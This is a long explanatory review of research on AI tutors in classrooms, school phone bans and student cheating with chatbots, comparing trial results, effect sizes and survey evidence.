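The trial by Chung and colleagues lasted longer than either of these, but it tested a narrower question. High school students in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course with practice problems and a chatbot tutor that avoided giving answers. All the students had the same tutor, and the lottery decided only whether they got the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order an algorithm chose for each student. The algorithm used students' attempts, their code changes and the quality of their chats with the tutor to estimate how well they understood the topic.

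On a written exam without devices, the students with individual sequences scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained nothing. The students with individual sequences completed nearly the same number of problems as the others but spent more time on them, and Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains the gain. A separate analysis of pilot data suggests that just assigning harder problems would not have had the same effect.

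Both groups in the trial had an AI tutor, so the 0.15 SD measures the benefit of improving the practice around the tutor, not the effect of the tutor itself. That fits the evidence from Bloom's mastery classes and from Tennessee, where practice seems to have produced most of the gain. The students had a strong reason to keep going, because the government-backed certificate counted in college applications. Even so, the analysis includes only 770 of the 1,047 who took part. It leaves out students who dropped out or whom the organizers flagged for cheating, among others. The proportion who left was similar in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but it describes only the students who finished the course.

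### Whole semesters at universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. It included 55 classes and 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and operations. Each instructor designed an AI tool for their own course, with technical help from the research team. Some built tutors for exam practice, some built coaches that asked questions, and some built simulations in which students interviewed an imaginary company. A lottery decided which classes started using the tools at once and which waited a term.

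Li and colleagues compared scores on exams taken without AI to scores from earlier years of the same courses. Scores rose by 0.26 SD more in the classes with AI, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Attendance, homework and other measures of engagement did not change. They attribute the gain to giving instructors freedom instead of having a university or researchers impose a tool. They may be right, but the trial didn't test this explanation because it had no group with an imposed tool. The instructors had also agreed to design something new for their course, which many professors would not do.

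Jing Liu's Maryland experiment, which added an AI assistant to college courses, had the opposite result. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD, and first-generation students seemed to lose more than others.

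Li and colleagues measured performance on supervised exams, while the other trial used final grades, which often include homework and participation. Those scores may fall when students turn to a chatbot instead of the course website. This might explain some of the gap between a loss of 0.37 SD and a gain of 0.26 SD, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Both trials took place in real courses and lasted at least a full semester, so the usual complaint about short experiments doesn't apply. For now, forecasters can't be confident that adding AI to a college course will have a positive effect.

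### How close the trials come to normal use

The table orders the trials by how closely they resemble what a school or university would do without researchers. The order is a judgment, and some neighboring rows could be swapped.

| Trial | Length | Unusual support | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | two school years | reserved sessions with a teacher present | other remedial work | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
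| 19 universities | up to three semesters | technical help for instructors | the usual course | +0.26 SD |
| Maryland | one semester | an assistant that researchers assigned to courses | the same course without it | −0.37 SD (grades) |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | eight weeks | devices, and a monitor in every school | ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Python, Taipei | five months | a new platform and an official certificate | the same tutor with a fixed order of problems | +0.15 SD |
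| Copilot, Nigeria | six weeks | teacher-led sessions after school | no sessions | +0.31 SD (English: +0.23) |
| LearnLM, Eedi | seven weeks | an expert checking every message | human tutors | +5.5 points on one question, possibly zero |
| Harvard physics | two lessons | a tutor written for those lessons | an active-learning class | about twice the gain |

The gains don't rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if unusual support were the only thing inflating them. This is partly because the trials also differ in country, subject and comparison. The table is more useful for choosing which trial to rely on. For an American district that plans to offer an optional tutor with practice software, the Tennessee trial is the best guide because Oreopoulos and Low measured that arrangement over two years. The Sierra Leone trial is a better guide for a country where teachers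 would use the tutor in scheduled lessons, if someone keeps the devices working. The Harvard trial can help people designing a tutor, but a school system should not base a forecast on it.

### "Years of learning"

Few newspaper readers know what 0.26 SD means, so researchers and companies often translate such results into school time. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, described Google's result from an eight-week trial as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, and 1.8 to 2.5 years for students who reached the full 12 hours. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that students in Edo State had made 1.5 to 2 years of progress in six weeks.

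A gain is converted into years of schooling by dividing it by the amount that students normally learn in a year. Chung and colleagues explain the usual rates in a footnote. One World Bank benchmark, based on surveys of adults' reading skills in low- and middle-income countries, puts a year of schooling at 0.15 to 0.21 SD. In school systems with stronger results, such as those in the United States and Finland, a year is worth about 0.20 to 0.30 SD. Google's figures match the World Bank rate: 0.258 / 0.21 = 1.2 years, and 0.258 / 0.15 = 1.7 years. The Nigerian figures match it too. For Taipei, Chung and colleagues used the higher rate, which converted their gain into fewer years.

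| Trial | Gain | At 0.15–0.21 SD a year | At 0.20–0.30 SD a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 SD | 1.5–2.1 years (published as 1.5–2) | 1.0–1.6 years |
| Sierra Leone | 0.258 SD | 1.2–1.7 years (published) | 0.9–1.3 years |
| Taipei | 0.15 SD | 9–12 months | 6–9 months (published) |

The rate is a defensible choice in each case, but the same gain converts to more years of schooling in a country where students normally learn less in a year. At the slower rate, the 0.08 SD effect in the second year of the Tennessee trial, which nobody has described as a breakthrough, would convert to five or six months of schooling.

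Reporting gains in years of progress also encourages readers to extrapolate. If students made 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress every eight weeks, they would make between five and eight years of progress in a 36-week school year, which no one expects. Nor does a test gain equal to a year of progress mean that students learned a further year's content. Half of the questions in the Sierra Leone test covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and nobody there learned next year's mathematics. Forecasters who start from a headline in years should first convert it back to standard deviations.

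### Who ran the trials

Most of these trials had organizers with a stake in the result. Google helped run the Eedi and Sierra Leone trials of its own models, and Eedi was testing a service on its own platform. The instructors at Harvard and the researchers in Taipei had built the tutors they tested. In Nigeria, World Bank staff evaluated a World Bank program. The results may still be right, since developers are often the only people with the money and access to run a trial. The Tennessee trial shows that results for a well-known product can also disappoint its maker.

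The trials' safeguards varied. In Sierra Leone, the researchers registered their plan beforehand, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helped to pay for that trial. The Taipei researchers hired outside graders. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, the paper on the Nigerian trial, for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. Their rerun rules out calculation mistakes, but it doesn't show whether six weeks of Copilot did more than six weeks of ordinary English lessons would have.

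Unpublished results are a harder problem, because outsiders can't know how many exist. Eedi warns in its newsletter that a reader may see ten positive papers while 100 null results go unpublished. Google describes the Sierra Leone report as the first from a series of trials in several countries. One of them, in Indian eighth- and ninth-grade classrooms, was due to end in June 2026, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Google has promised to publish the later trials' results too. If it does, their average will be a better basis for forecasts than the Sierra Leone result.

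Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a more independent effort. Accelerate, an American organization that funds tutoring research, commissioned outside evaluations of AI tools in real classrooms during the 2025–26 school year. In September 2026 it promised to publish a summary of every study over the following months, including the disappointing and inconclusive ones.

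## Phone bans and what students do instead

The effect of a phone ban on learning depends on what students do with the time they used to spend on their phones. Some will listen to the teacher, while others will talk to a neighbor, stare out of the window or open a game on a school laptop. Trials of AI tutors measure the effect of adding a technology rather than removing one.

Suppose the average student loses a tenth of every lesson to phones, and a ban turns all of that time back into learning. In a strong school system, where students gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, the ban would add 0.02 to 0.03 SD. If students spend half of the recovered time chatting, the gain falls to 0.01 to 0.015 SD. If teachers also spend one minute of each 50-minute lesson enforcing the ban, everyone loses 2 percent of a year's progress, or about 0.005 SD. This is a rough calculation with invented inputs. But for a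 ban to raise scores by 0.2 SD in a year, phones would have to be preventing most of a year's learning, or the ban would have to help in some other way, such as by improving attendance.

### What people expected

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and one of the best-known supporters of phone-free schools, has argued that phones in school disrupt learning, weaken friendships and contribute to rising anxiety and depression (recounted in Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of School Phone Bans*). A Florida state representative expected "a less distracted classroom and a better learning environment" (quoted in Figlio and Özek, 2025, *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*). When Chile passed a national ban on phones in class, its education minister said it would help students concentrate and so learn more (AP, *Chile becomes latest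 country to ban smartphone use during class*). None of these predictions included a size or date for the effects.

Opponents expected trouble with enforcement, and some predicted that students would find ways around the rules. Opponents also pointed out that teachers use phones in lessons, that a phone may be the main device for students in poorer schools, and that parents want to reach their children in an emergency.

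In a February 2026 survey with the polling company Gallup, Allcott and colleagues asked roughly 1,800 parents, and one child of each, to imagine a rule that kept phones in locked pouches all day. They coded each answer as −1 (expected things to get worse, or opposed the rule), 0 (expected no change, or was neutral) or 1 (expected things to improve, or supported the rule). An average of +0.37 means that the share of positive answers exceeded the share of negative ones by 37 percentage points.

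| Expected effect of locked pouches | Parents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| Relationships between students | +0.46 | +0.14 |
| Mental health | +0.60 | +0.22 |
| Support for the rule | +0.37 | −0.35 |

Students opposed the pouches, but on balance they too expected some benefit. These answers are not pure forecasts, since 39 percent of the students said their school already restricted phones all day. The answers also don't show how large an improvement parents had in mind when they expected better scores.

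### Locked pouches in American schools

Yondr sells fabric pouches with a magnetic lock. Students seal their phones inside when they arrive at school, carry the pouches with them and unlock them at the end of the day. Allcott and colleagues obtained Yondr's records for 4,607 US public schools that had bought pouches since 2014. Their test-score analysis compares 1,777 middle and high schools that started using pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with about 43,000 schools that had not.

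Schools that bought pouches were more often in cities (58 percent, against 27 percent of other schools) and had much lower earlier test scores. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the buyers in size, location, neighborhood income and racial mix. The weights were not based on test scores, but they also brought the two groups' earlier scores almost level. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, and found that scores in the two groups had been moving in parallel before the pouches arrived. They had published their analysis plan in advance.

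Few of the schools that adopted pouches had let students use phones freely before. According to a teacher survey, about 62 percent had required students to keep phones out of sight, and 23 percent had no formal policy. Most comparison schools had loose rules too. The study therefore measures the effect of replacing a weak rule with a strict one.

The pouches did reduce phone use. Teachers in schools with pouches estimated that the share of students using phones for personal reasons in class had fallen from 61 percent to 13 percent. The share fell by 25 percentage points in other schools, some of which had also tightened their rules. Teachers' satisfaction with their school's policy rose from 26 to 75 percent in schools with pouches, twice the rise elsewhere. The earlier figures relied on teachers' memories, and the surveyed schools were in richer areas than most pouch schools. But location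 signals from phones inside school buildings also fell, by roughly 30 percent by the third year. Those signals include adults' phones and phones that are on but not in use, so students' use probably fell by more.

Test scores barely changed. The average effect was −0.002 SD, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008 SD. They also estimated what a perfectly enforced ban might achieve, assuming that gains are proportional to the drop in phone use. If pouches cut use by 80 percent, as the teachers' reports suggest, ending it completely would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD. If pouches cut use by only 20 percent, the limit would be 0.04 SD, which is still small by Kraft's standard. These figures come from the May 2026 version of the study. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a September revision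 still found an effect near zero.

The average combines a small gain in high schools with a small loss in middle schools. High school mathematics scores rose by 0.024 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 51st percentile, while middle school scores fell by about 0.012 SD. High schools had more to gain, since 72 percent of high school teachers in a Pew Research Center survey called phone distraction a major problem, against 33 percent of middle school teachers. The pouches also cut phone activity more in high schools. Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger students also have less self-control and may be more likely to replace the phone with another disruption.

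The researchers call these explanations speculative because they had no record of what students did instead. Students in pouch schools did not report paying more attention in class, which fits the idea that other distractions replaced phones. This is weak evidence, though, because reported attention in those schools was already following a different trend from comparison schools before the pouches. Students may also have turned to school laptops. Most US public schools now provide a device for every student, so a pouch often locks away only one of a student's two screens.

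### The first year and the years after

Florida passed the first statewide school phone law in the United States in 2023. The law covered only class time, but the large urban district that Figlio and Özek studied required students to keep phones silent and in their bags all day. The rule began at every school in the district at the same time, so the researchers compared schools where students had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. They estimated students' phone use from the drop in phone activity at each school on days when teachers worked and students stayed home.

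The district began punishing students for breaking the rule in September 2023, about a month into the school year. Suspensions in the following month were more than double those of the month before, and 25 percent higher than in the same month a year earlier. The second comparison is fairer, because schools probably suspend fewer students in the first weeks of a year. The ban raised suspensions by 12 percent in its first year, compared with the schools where students had used phones less. In-school suspensions, which remove students from class but keep them in the building, rose by about 20 percent overall and about 30 percent for Black students. Figlio described this to The Hechinger Report as "a rocky start".

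Most of the increase in suspensions had disappeared by the second year. Suspensions in elementary schools fell below what they would have been without a ban, while in middle and high schools they were still somewhat high but falling. The pattern was similar in the pouch schools, where suspensions were about 16 percent higher in the first year and then returned to near their earlier level. Part of the early rise may not reflect worse behavior. A ban creates a new offense, so a school that enforces it will record more offenses even if students behave as before. Suspensions still harm the students who receive them, and in Florida that harm fell most heavily on Black students.

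Students' well-being in the pouch schools fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year and was 0.16 SD above its starting point by the third. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the well-being of adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks rose by 0.09 SD. But the fall and the rise in the pouch schools come mostly from different schools. Those that adopted pouches in 2022–23 saw little change at first and an improvement later. Those that adopted them in 2024–25 saw a large fall, and the study ended before their later years. These schools may recover, or they may differ from the earlier ones in some lasting way. Only a small share of schools ran the survey, which adds to the uncertainty.

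Thomas Dee, one of the researchers, said in *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026) that benefits may come as schools adjust. Two studies support this for discipline, but the evidence on test scores is mixed. In Florida, spring scores in the second year were 1.1 percentile points (about 0.03 SD) higher than they would have been without the ban. In the pouch study, the schools that had used pouches longest had slightly lower scores in the years after they started.

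Attendance may explain part of the difference. Figlio and Özek estimate that the Florida ban's reduction in unexcused absences accounted for nearly half of the score gain in middle and high schools. The pouches had no such effect on attendance. A ban can raise scores by bringing in students who would otherwise have skipped school, even if the students already there do nothing more useful with their time.

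Florida is another example of how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. According to Education Next's *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?*, the district's scores rose about 3.5 percentile points between May 2023 and the end of the second year. Figlio and Özek estimate the ban's effect at about a third of that. Their method probably understates the effect, because the comparison schools were under the same ban. But students were also recovering from the pandemic during those years, so it would be a mistake to credit the ban with the whole rise.

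### What a hundredth of a standard deviation is worth

In November 2026, a team from Harvard and the testing organization NWEA published a second national study of American phone bans, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026). It followed about 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools who took the same test each fall and spring. Schools with locked pouches gained an extra 0.01 SD a year in mathematics and reading. Barshay gives the combined figure as 0.0087 SD.

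Newspapers reported this as good news, while Barshay called the gains tiny. The results of the two national studies differ less than that coverage suggests. Allcott and colleagues ruled out average gains above 0.008 SD, and a gain of 0.0087 SD is barely above that limit. Their study used average scores for whole schools, while the Harvard team had each student's results and could detect smaller changes.

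The studies also measure different things. Burland and colleagues estimate how much more a student learns each year with a locked phone, and they found that the extra growth continued after the first year. If these gains kept adding up and none faded, a student with a locked phone from sixth grade to the end of high school would finish about 7 × 0.0087 = 0.06 SD ahead. Eighth-graders' scores on the national test fell by 0.28 SD in reading and 0.30 SD in mathematics between 2013 and 2024, so seven years of pouches would offset about a fifth of the loss. Someone who blames phones for most of the decline could reply that students still use them for many hours outside school.

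Burland and colleagues describe 0.01 SD as one to two weeks of extra teaching a year. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist on the team, argued for pouches to Barshay on cost, since a pouch costs about $25 and tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per student. If tutoring costs $2,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD, the gain is 0.015 SD per $100. A $25 pouch that raises scores by 0.0087 SD gains about 0.035 SD per $100, more than twice as much. Kane's argument is a good reason to buy pouches, but a school can't double the effect by buying a second pouch for the same student. The price also leaves out the staff time needed to enforce the rule and the lessons that suspended students miss.

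Burland and colleagues found no larger gain from phone bans for students who began the year with low scores, although supporters had hoped struggling students would benefit most because their scores have fallen furthest since 2013. They did find that fewer students had a very bad year in reading, whatever their starting scores, and suggest that some students lose a lot of ground because of their phones. Their results for state laws are less reliable because scores in the states that banned phones in 2025–26 had already been moving differently from those in other states. The states with bans had gains of 0.015 to 0.019 SD in some subjects.

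### Why the results differ between countries

Some researchers have found much larger effects outside the United States. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, 2026) studies Rio de Janeiro, which banned phones in class in August 2023 and throughout the school day in February 2024. It also summarizes earlier studies in England, Spain, Norway and Sweden. *The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms* (Shi and Villarroel, 2026) examines Chile before its national ban, when individual teachers often set the rules.

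| Place | Rule | Compared with | Effect on scores or grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Allcott and colleagues) | phones in locked pouches all day | similar schools, mostly with looser rules | about zero |
| United States (Burland and colleagues) | phones in locked pouches all day | similar schools without pouches | +0.01 SD a year |
| Florida, one district | phones silent and in bags all day | schools with less phone use before the ban | +0.6 percentile points, about +0.015 SD |
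| Rio de Janeiro | no phones except for teacher-led work | schools that were already strict | +0.06 SD |
| England, 2001–2011 | bans by individual schools | schools without a ban at the time | +0.07 SD |
| Spain | bans in two regions | other regions | about +0.10 SD |
| Norway | bans by individual middle schools | schools without a ban at the time | higher grades for girls |
| Sweden | bans by individual schools | schools without a ban at the time | none |
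| Chile, 2017–2019 | each teacher's own rule | the same teacher in another year, or the same student in another subject | none |
| India, colleges | phones in a box during lectures | classes with no ban, chosen by lottery | +0.07 SD |

Some of the variation comes from how much the rule changed what students did. In Chile, teachers' restrictions reduced the share of eighth-graders who used phones in class for entertainment by 3 percentage points and had no effect on tenth-graders. The only change Shi and Villarroel found in eighth-graders' learning was that students felt slightly less capable in the subject, though their test results were no worse. In Norway, too, girls gained less in schools that still allowed phones during breaks.

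Phones also changed. The English study covers 2001 to 2011, and for most of that period few students had a smartphone. A ban on TikTok could have a larger or smaller effect than a ban on texting. The Swedish researchers, who found no effect, studied more years when smartphones were common. They also noted that Swedish schools used phones and similar devices in lessons more than British schools did, so a ban there may have taken away something useful.

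The comparison group can push an estimate up or down. In Florida and Rio, every school came under the ban, so the researchers could measure only the extra effect on schools where the ban required a bigger change. According to principals in Rio, the share of schools where most or all students used phones in class fell from 52 to 19 percent among schools without strict rules before the ban, and from 40 to 15 percent among schools that already had them. Lichand and colleagues therefore argued that the full effect of the ban was larger than 0.06 SD, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 SD.

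That extrapolation needs caution because phone use fell by only 8 percentage points more in one group than in the other, yet scores rose by 0.06 SD more. If phones caused the whole difference, each phone put away would have to raise learning a great deal. Principals' recollections may be too rough to measure the change in use, or the looser schools may have improved for other reasons. Rio also changed its tests, performance pay and staffing around the same time, though scores in the two groups had moved together for two years beforehand. The April 2026 abstract gave a total effect of about 0.2 SD, but Lichand and colleagues report only the 0.06 SD in the later version's abstract.

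The Indian study is the only large randomized trial in the table. Nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges took part for a semester, and those in classes with a ban put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture. Their grades rose by 0.07 SD, and by about twice as much among weaker students, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where the lead researcher works. The figure in the 2025 draft was 0.086 SD, according to Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). Science and engineering students gained little.

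Observers who made unannounced visits to the Indian classes heard less chatter and saw fewer disruptions, so students there seem to have spent the freed time on the lecture. But the observers also noted that students looked more distracted in some ways, perhaps because they missed checking their phones, although the students didn't report this. These students were adults in lectures, and 12-year-olds might spend the same minutes very differently. The same caution applies to the West Point trial, whose 0.18 SD effect is many times what American schools have gained by removing phones.

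The groups that gained most from bans also vary from study to study. They were weaker students in England and India, girls in Norway, and boys in Florida. The pouch studies found no clear pattern, so there is little evidence yet for predicting that bans will close any particular gap.

### Which expectations held up

Strict bans reduced phone use, as some expected, and critics were mostly wrong that students would get around the pouches. Teachers are also happier, which matters to schools that struggle to keep them. Matthew Gentzkow, an economist who worked on both the pouch study and the Rio study, told Zaske that there is "solid evidence of real benefits" from the policies but that pouches alone don't change test scores dramatically.

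Phone bans have not been followed by a large rise in scores in the United States. It is harder to say whether the forecasts failed, because supporters rarely gave a number. A parent who expected some improvement may have been right, if the Harvard estimate is correct. A legislator who read the English and Spanish results in 2023 and expected a gain of 0.07 to 0.10 SD would have been wrong by a factor of about ten. This transfer error resembles those made with laptops, though the early phone studies were less one-sided, since the Swedish result was already available.

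Enforcing a ban caused trouble in the first year, as opponents predicted, but the trouble did not last. In the Indian colleges, students who had lived with the ban became more supportive of it. The evidence on whether bans reduce bullying is mixed. Researchers in Spain and Norway found less of it, while students in American pouch schools thought online bullying was just as likely as before. Much online bullying takes place after school, when the phones are out of the pouches. Some evidence that bans improve mental health comes from the later years of the pouch study and from Norway, where girls had fewer consultations for psychological symptoms.

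### Banning AI in class

Most of what students do on their phones in class has nothing to do with the lesson, so a phone ban rarely takes away much learning. But students use chatbots mainly for schoolwork, so an AI ban would stop some students from avoiding the work and others from getting help with it.

An invented example shows how these effects could cancel out. Suppose a quarter of students have a chatbot do 20 hours of their classwork a year, and they would learn 0.005 SD an hour by doing it themselves. If a ban leads half of them to do the work, while the rest copy from a classmate or leave it blank, the average gain over all students is 0.25 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.005 = 0.0125 SD. Suppose another quarter had used the chatbot as a tutor for 20 hours, and learned 0.002 SD an hour more than they would have without it. Losing the tutor lowers the average over all students by 0.25 × 20 × 0.002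 = 0.01 SD. The net gain is 0.0025 SD, which is too small for any study of a single district to detect. Anyone who forecasts a large effect from a ban, good or bad, is assuming that one of these groups is much bigger than the other.

AI rules are likely to be harder to enforce than phone bans, because a school can lock up a phone, but a chatbot runs on the laptop the school handed out. Blocking chatbots on school devices, or returning to pen and paper for some lessons, would be closest to locking phones in pouches. Leaving the decision to each teacher would be closer to the approach in Chile, where the rules hardly changed what students did. A school that wants to know whether its AI rule works should therefore check whether students use AI less before looking at test scores, just as the phone researchers checked phone use first.

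The AI experiments in Maryland and at 19 universities had opposite results, but neither tested a ban. The researchers varied whether a course supplied an AI tool, not whether students could use a public chatbot.

An experiment with phones is a better model for testing AI rules because it separated use for lessons from free use. Shi and Villarroel report that students who used phones for specific learning activities learned more than classmates without phones, while those with free access and no guidance did worse. The researchers concluded that schools should let older teenagers use phones but direct them to learning tasks (LSE, *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens*, 2025). If AI follows the same pattern, students would learn more under a ban than with free use, but less than with well-guided use, so the effect of banning AI would depend on which kind of use a school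 had before. A trial could check this by assigning classes to a ban, free use or guided use, recording how much students actually use AI, and testing everyone without it. It should run for at least two years, because results under new phone rules have been worst in the first year.

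## Cheating before and after chatbots

Cheating with AI here means using a chatbot on schoolwork in a way the rules for that work forbid. Pasting a chatbot's paragraph into an essay breaks the rules in most courses, but some courses now require students to work with AI. Many students don't know which rules apply. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) describes a survey in which most students took tests without knowing whether AI was allowed.

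This makes the share of students who use AI a poor measure of cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 94 percent had used AI to help with assessed work, but mostly in ways that many teachers accept.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Think it acceptable |
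|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | 61% | 58% |
| Summarize an article | 49% | 50% |
| Generate text, then edit it themselves | 25% | 23% |
| Put AI text directly into the work | 12% | 15% |

Only the last row is close to what most people mean by cheating, and some of that 12 percent may have had permission. In the 2024 survey, 3 percent had put AI text directly into their work and 3 percent thought it acceptable. Both numbers have grown. This makes it harder to measure cheating by asking students whether they cheat, because as more students come to see pasting AI text as normal, fewer of those who do it will call it cheating.

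A student who lets a chatbot write an essay learns about as little whether or not the teacher allows it. How much learning students lose is a separate question from how often they break the rules, and the evidence on learning loss is stronger.

### How much students cheated before ChatGPT

Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) cites surveys of more than 70,000 American high school students between 2002 and 2015, in which about 64 percent had cheated on a test. Kappan, a magazine for educators, cites older studies in which more than 80 percent had cheated in some way. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, argues that cheating was also a problem in colleges long before ChatGPT. Students were already seeking answers online. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a count of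 student requests to Chegg, a homework-help site, in five science and technology subjects. Requests rose 196 percent between the spring and summer of 2019 and the same months of 2020, when exams had moved online.

The baseline error is to count every case of cheating with AI as an extra case. Suppose 650 of a school's 1,000 students already cheat in some way. After chatbots arrive, 300 students use them to cheat. If 250 of those would otherwise have copied from a friend, and the other 50 would not have cheated, the number of cheaters has risen by 50, not 300.

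Cheating may have increased even though the share of students who cheat has held steady. A student who used to copy one worksheet a month and now has a chatbot do every assignment counts as one cheater both times. Because about 65 percent of students already cheat at least occasionally, much of the room for an increase is in how often they cheat.

### "The essay is dead" and "nothing has changed"

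In December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, The Atlantic published Stephen Marche's *The College Essay Is Dead* and Daniel Herman's *The End of High-School English*. The claims in these titles are hard to check, because teachers can keep assigning essays no matter who writes them. Marche did give a timetable, guessing that universities would need ten years to face the change: two for students to learn the technology, three more for professors to notice, and five for administrators to decide what to do.

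His forecast was about right for students and much too slow for everyone else. Fears about cheating grew in the first few months, according to 6abc's *Controversial AI ChatGPT didn't increase cheating in high schools, Stanford study finds*. By December 2025, 65 percent of the British undergraduates said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. At Princeton, scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, Topaz and Bahl report. Take-home exams at one university are a small part of education, but counting them tests the 2022 forecasts better than asking whether the essay is dead.

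Denise Pope, a senior lecturer at Stanford, made the opposite claim. She co-founded Challenge Success, a non-profit that had surveyed high school students about cheating for more than 15 years. The surveys are anonymous and ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word, rather than whether a student cheats. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Pope said that 60 to 70 percent of students had long reported at least one such act in the previous month, and that the share had stayed the same or fallen slightly in 2023. Those surveys covered more than 40 high schools. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), which Pope wrote with her colleague Victor Lee and others, compared three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and reported that cheating had remained relatively stable.

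Lee told Spector that "this may change" as students got to know the technology. Newspapers were less careful. *ChatGPT hasn't fueled cheating in schools*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Star, said that ChatGPT's arrival had not led to more cheating and asked whether teenagers knew something adults didn't. Lee himself went beyond the data once, when he said the idea that honest students would suddenly have AI write all their papers was unfounded. This was a forecast based on students' opinions of what a chatbot should be allowed to do.

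### Whether the verdict came too early

In 2023, only 13 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026). If all of them had used it to cheat, and 65 percent of them, like other students, were cheating already, the share of students who cheat would have risen by 0.13 × 0.35, or 4.6 percentage points. If only a third of them had used it to cheat, the rise would have been 1.5 points. A change of that size is easy to miss when the baseline is "60 to 70 percent". The 2023 surveys were good evidence against a sudden wave of cheating, but almost no evidence of what would happen once most students had a chatbot.

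By the fall of 2025, 54 percent of teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Part of the increase comes from the wording, because Pew's earlier question covered only ChatGPT. By the same calculation, cheating could now have risen by up to 19 points, which should be detectable in a survey.

The Stanford group's more recent surveys still show no general rise in cheating. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), by Ruishi Chen, Lee, Pope and colleagues, covers 4,354 students in six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and reports no change in the overall pattern. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) extends the series to fall 2025 and finds that most kinds of cheating have stayed level since early 2024. Students report less copying of homework, less working together when a teacher has told them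 to work alone, and slightly more use of chatbots as an unauthorized aid. These figures average how often students do each thing, which makes them better than a simple count of cheaters. They suggest that chatbots have partly replaced help from friends, as the baseline argument predicts. However, the sample shrank from 22,460 students to 6,499 in the last round, and the mix of schools may have changed too.

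The 2023 finding was early, but later surveys of the same kind have repeated it. It is still unclear whether students describe their own use of AI accurately. Some students give a very different account, including two brothers interviewed for Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It*, who said that most students now cheat most of the time.

### What students, detectors and misconduct records miss

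*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, conducted in the fall of 2025. One in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 59 percent said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Many news stories led with the 59 percent, but that figure measures how common teenagers think cheating is at their school. According to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), Pew did not ask the teenagers whether they had ever had a chatbot write an essay.

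*Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of a national sample of 1,003 American college students, and Dartmouth (2026) published the main results. Eleven percent said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, while 49 percent thought their peers did. For copying and pasting AI text with little editing, the figures were 8 and 50 percent.

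The two figures can both be right, so there is no need to split the difference and put the true rate near 30 percent. If 11 percent of a class of 30 look up the answers, that is about three people, and everyone else may know who they are. In an earlier survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, 60 percent said they used AI and 90 percent believed that the average student did. If 60 percent use AI, the average student does, and the 90 percent were right. The Hechinger Report misread the gap as a sign that students under-report their use.

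There is better evidence that students under-report. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 70 undergraduates in which researchers examined how students produced their work instead of asking them. A fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. If half of all users deny it, the national survey's 11 percent would imply a true rate of 22 percent. That is a rough guess from one small group, but it is close to the 20 to 34 percent found in other surveys designed to make it easier to admit to AI cheating.

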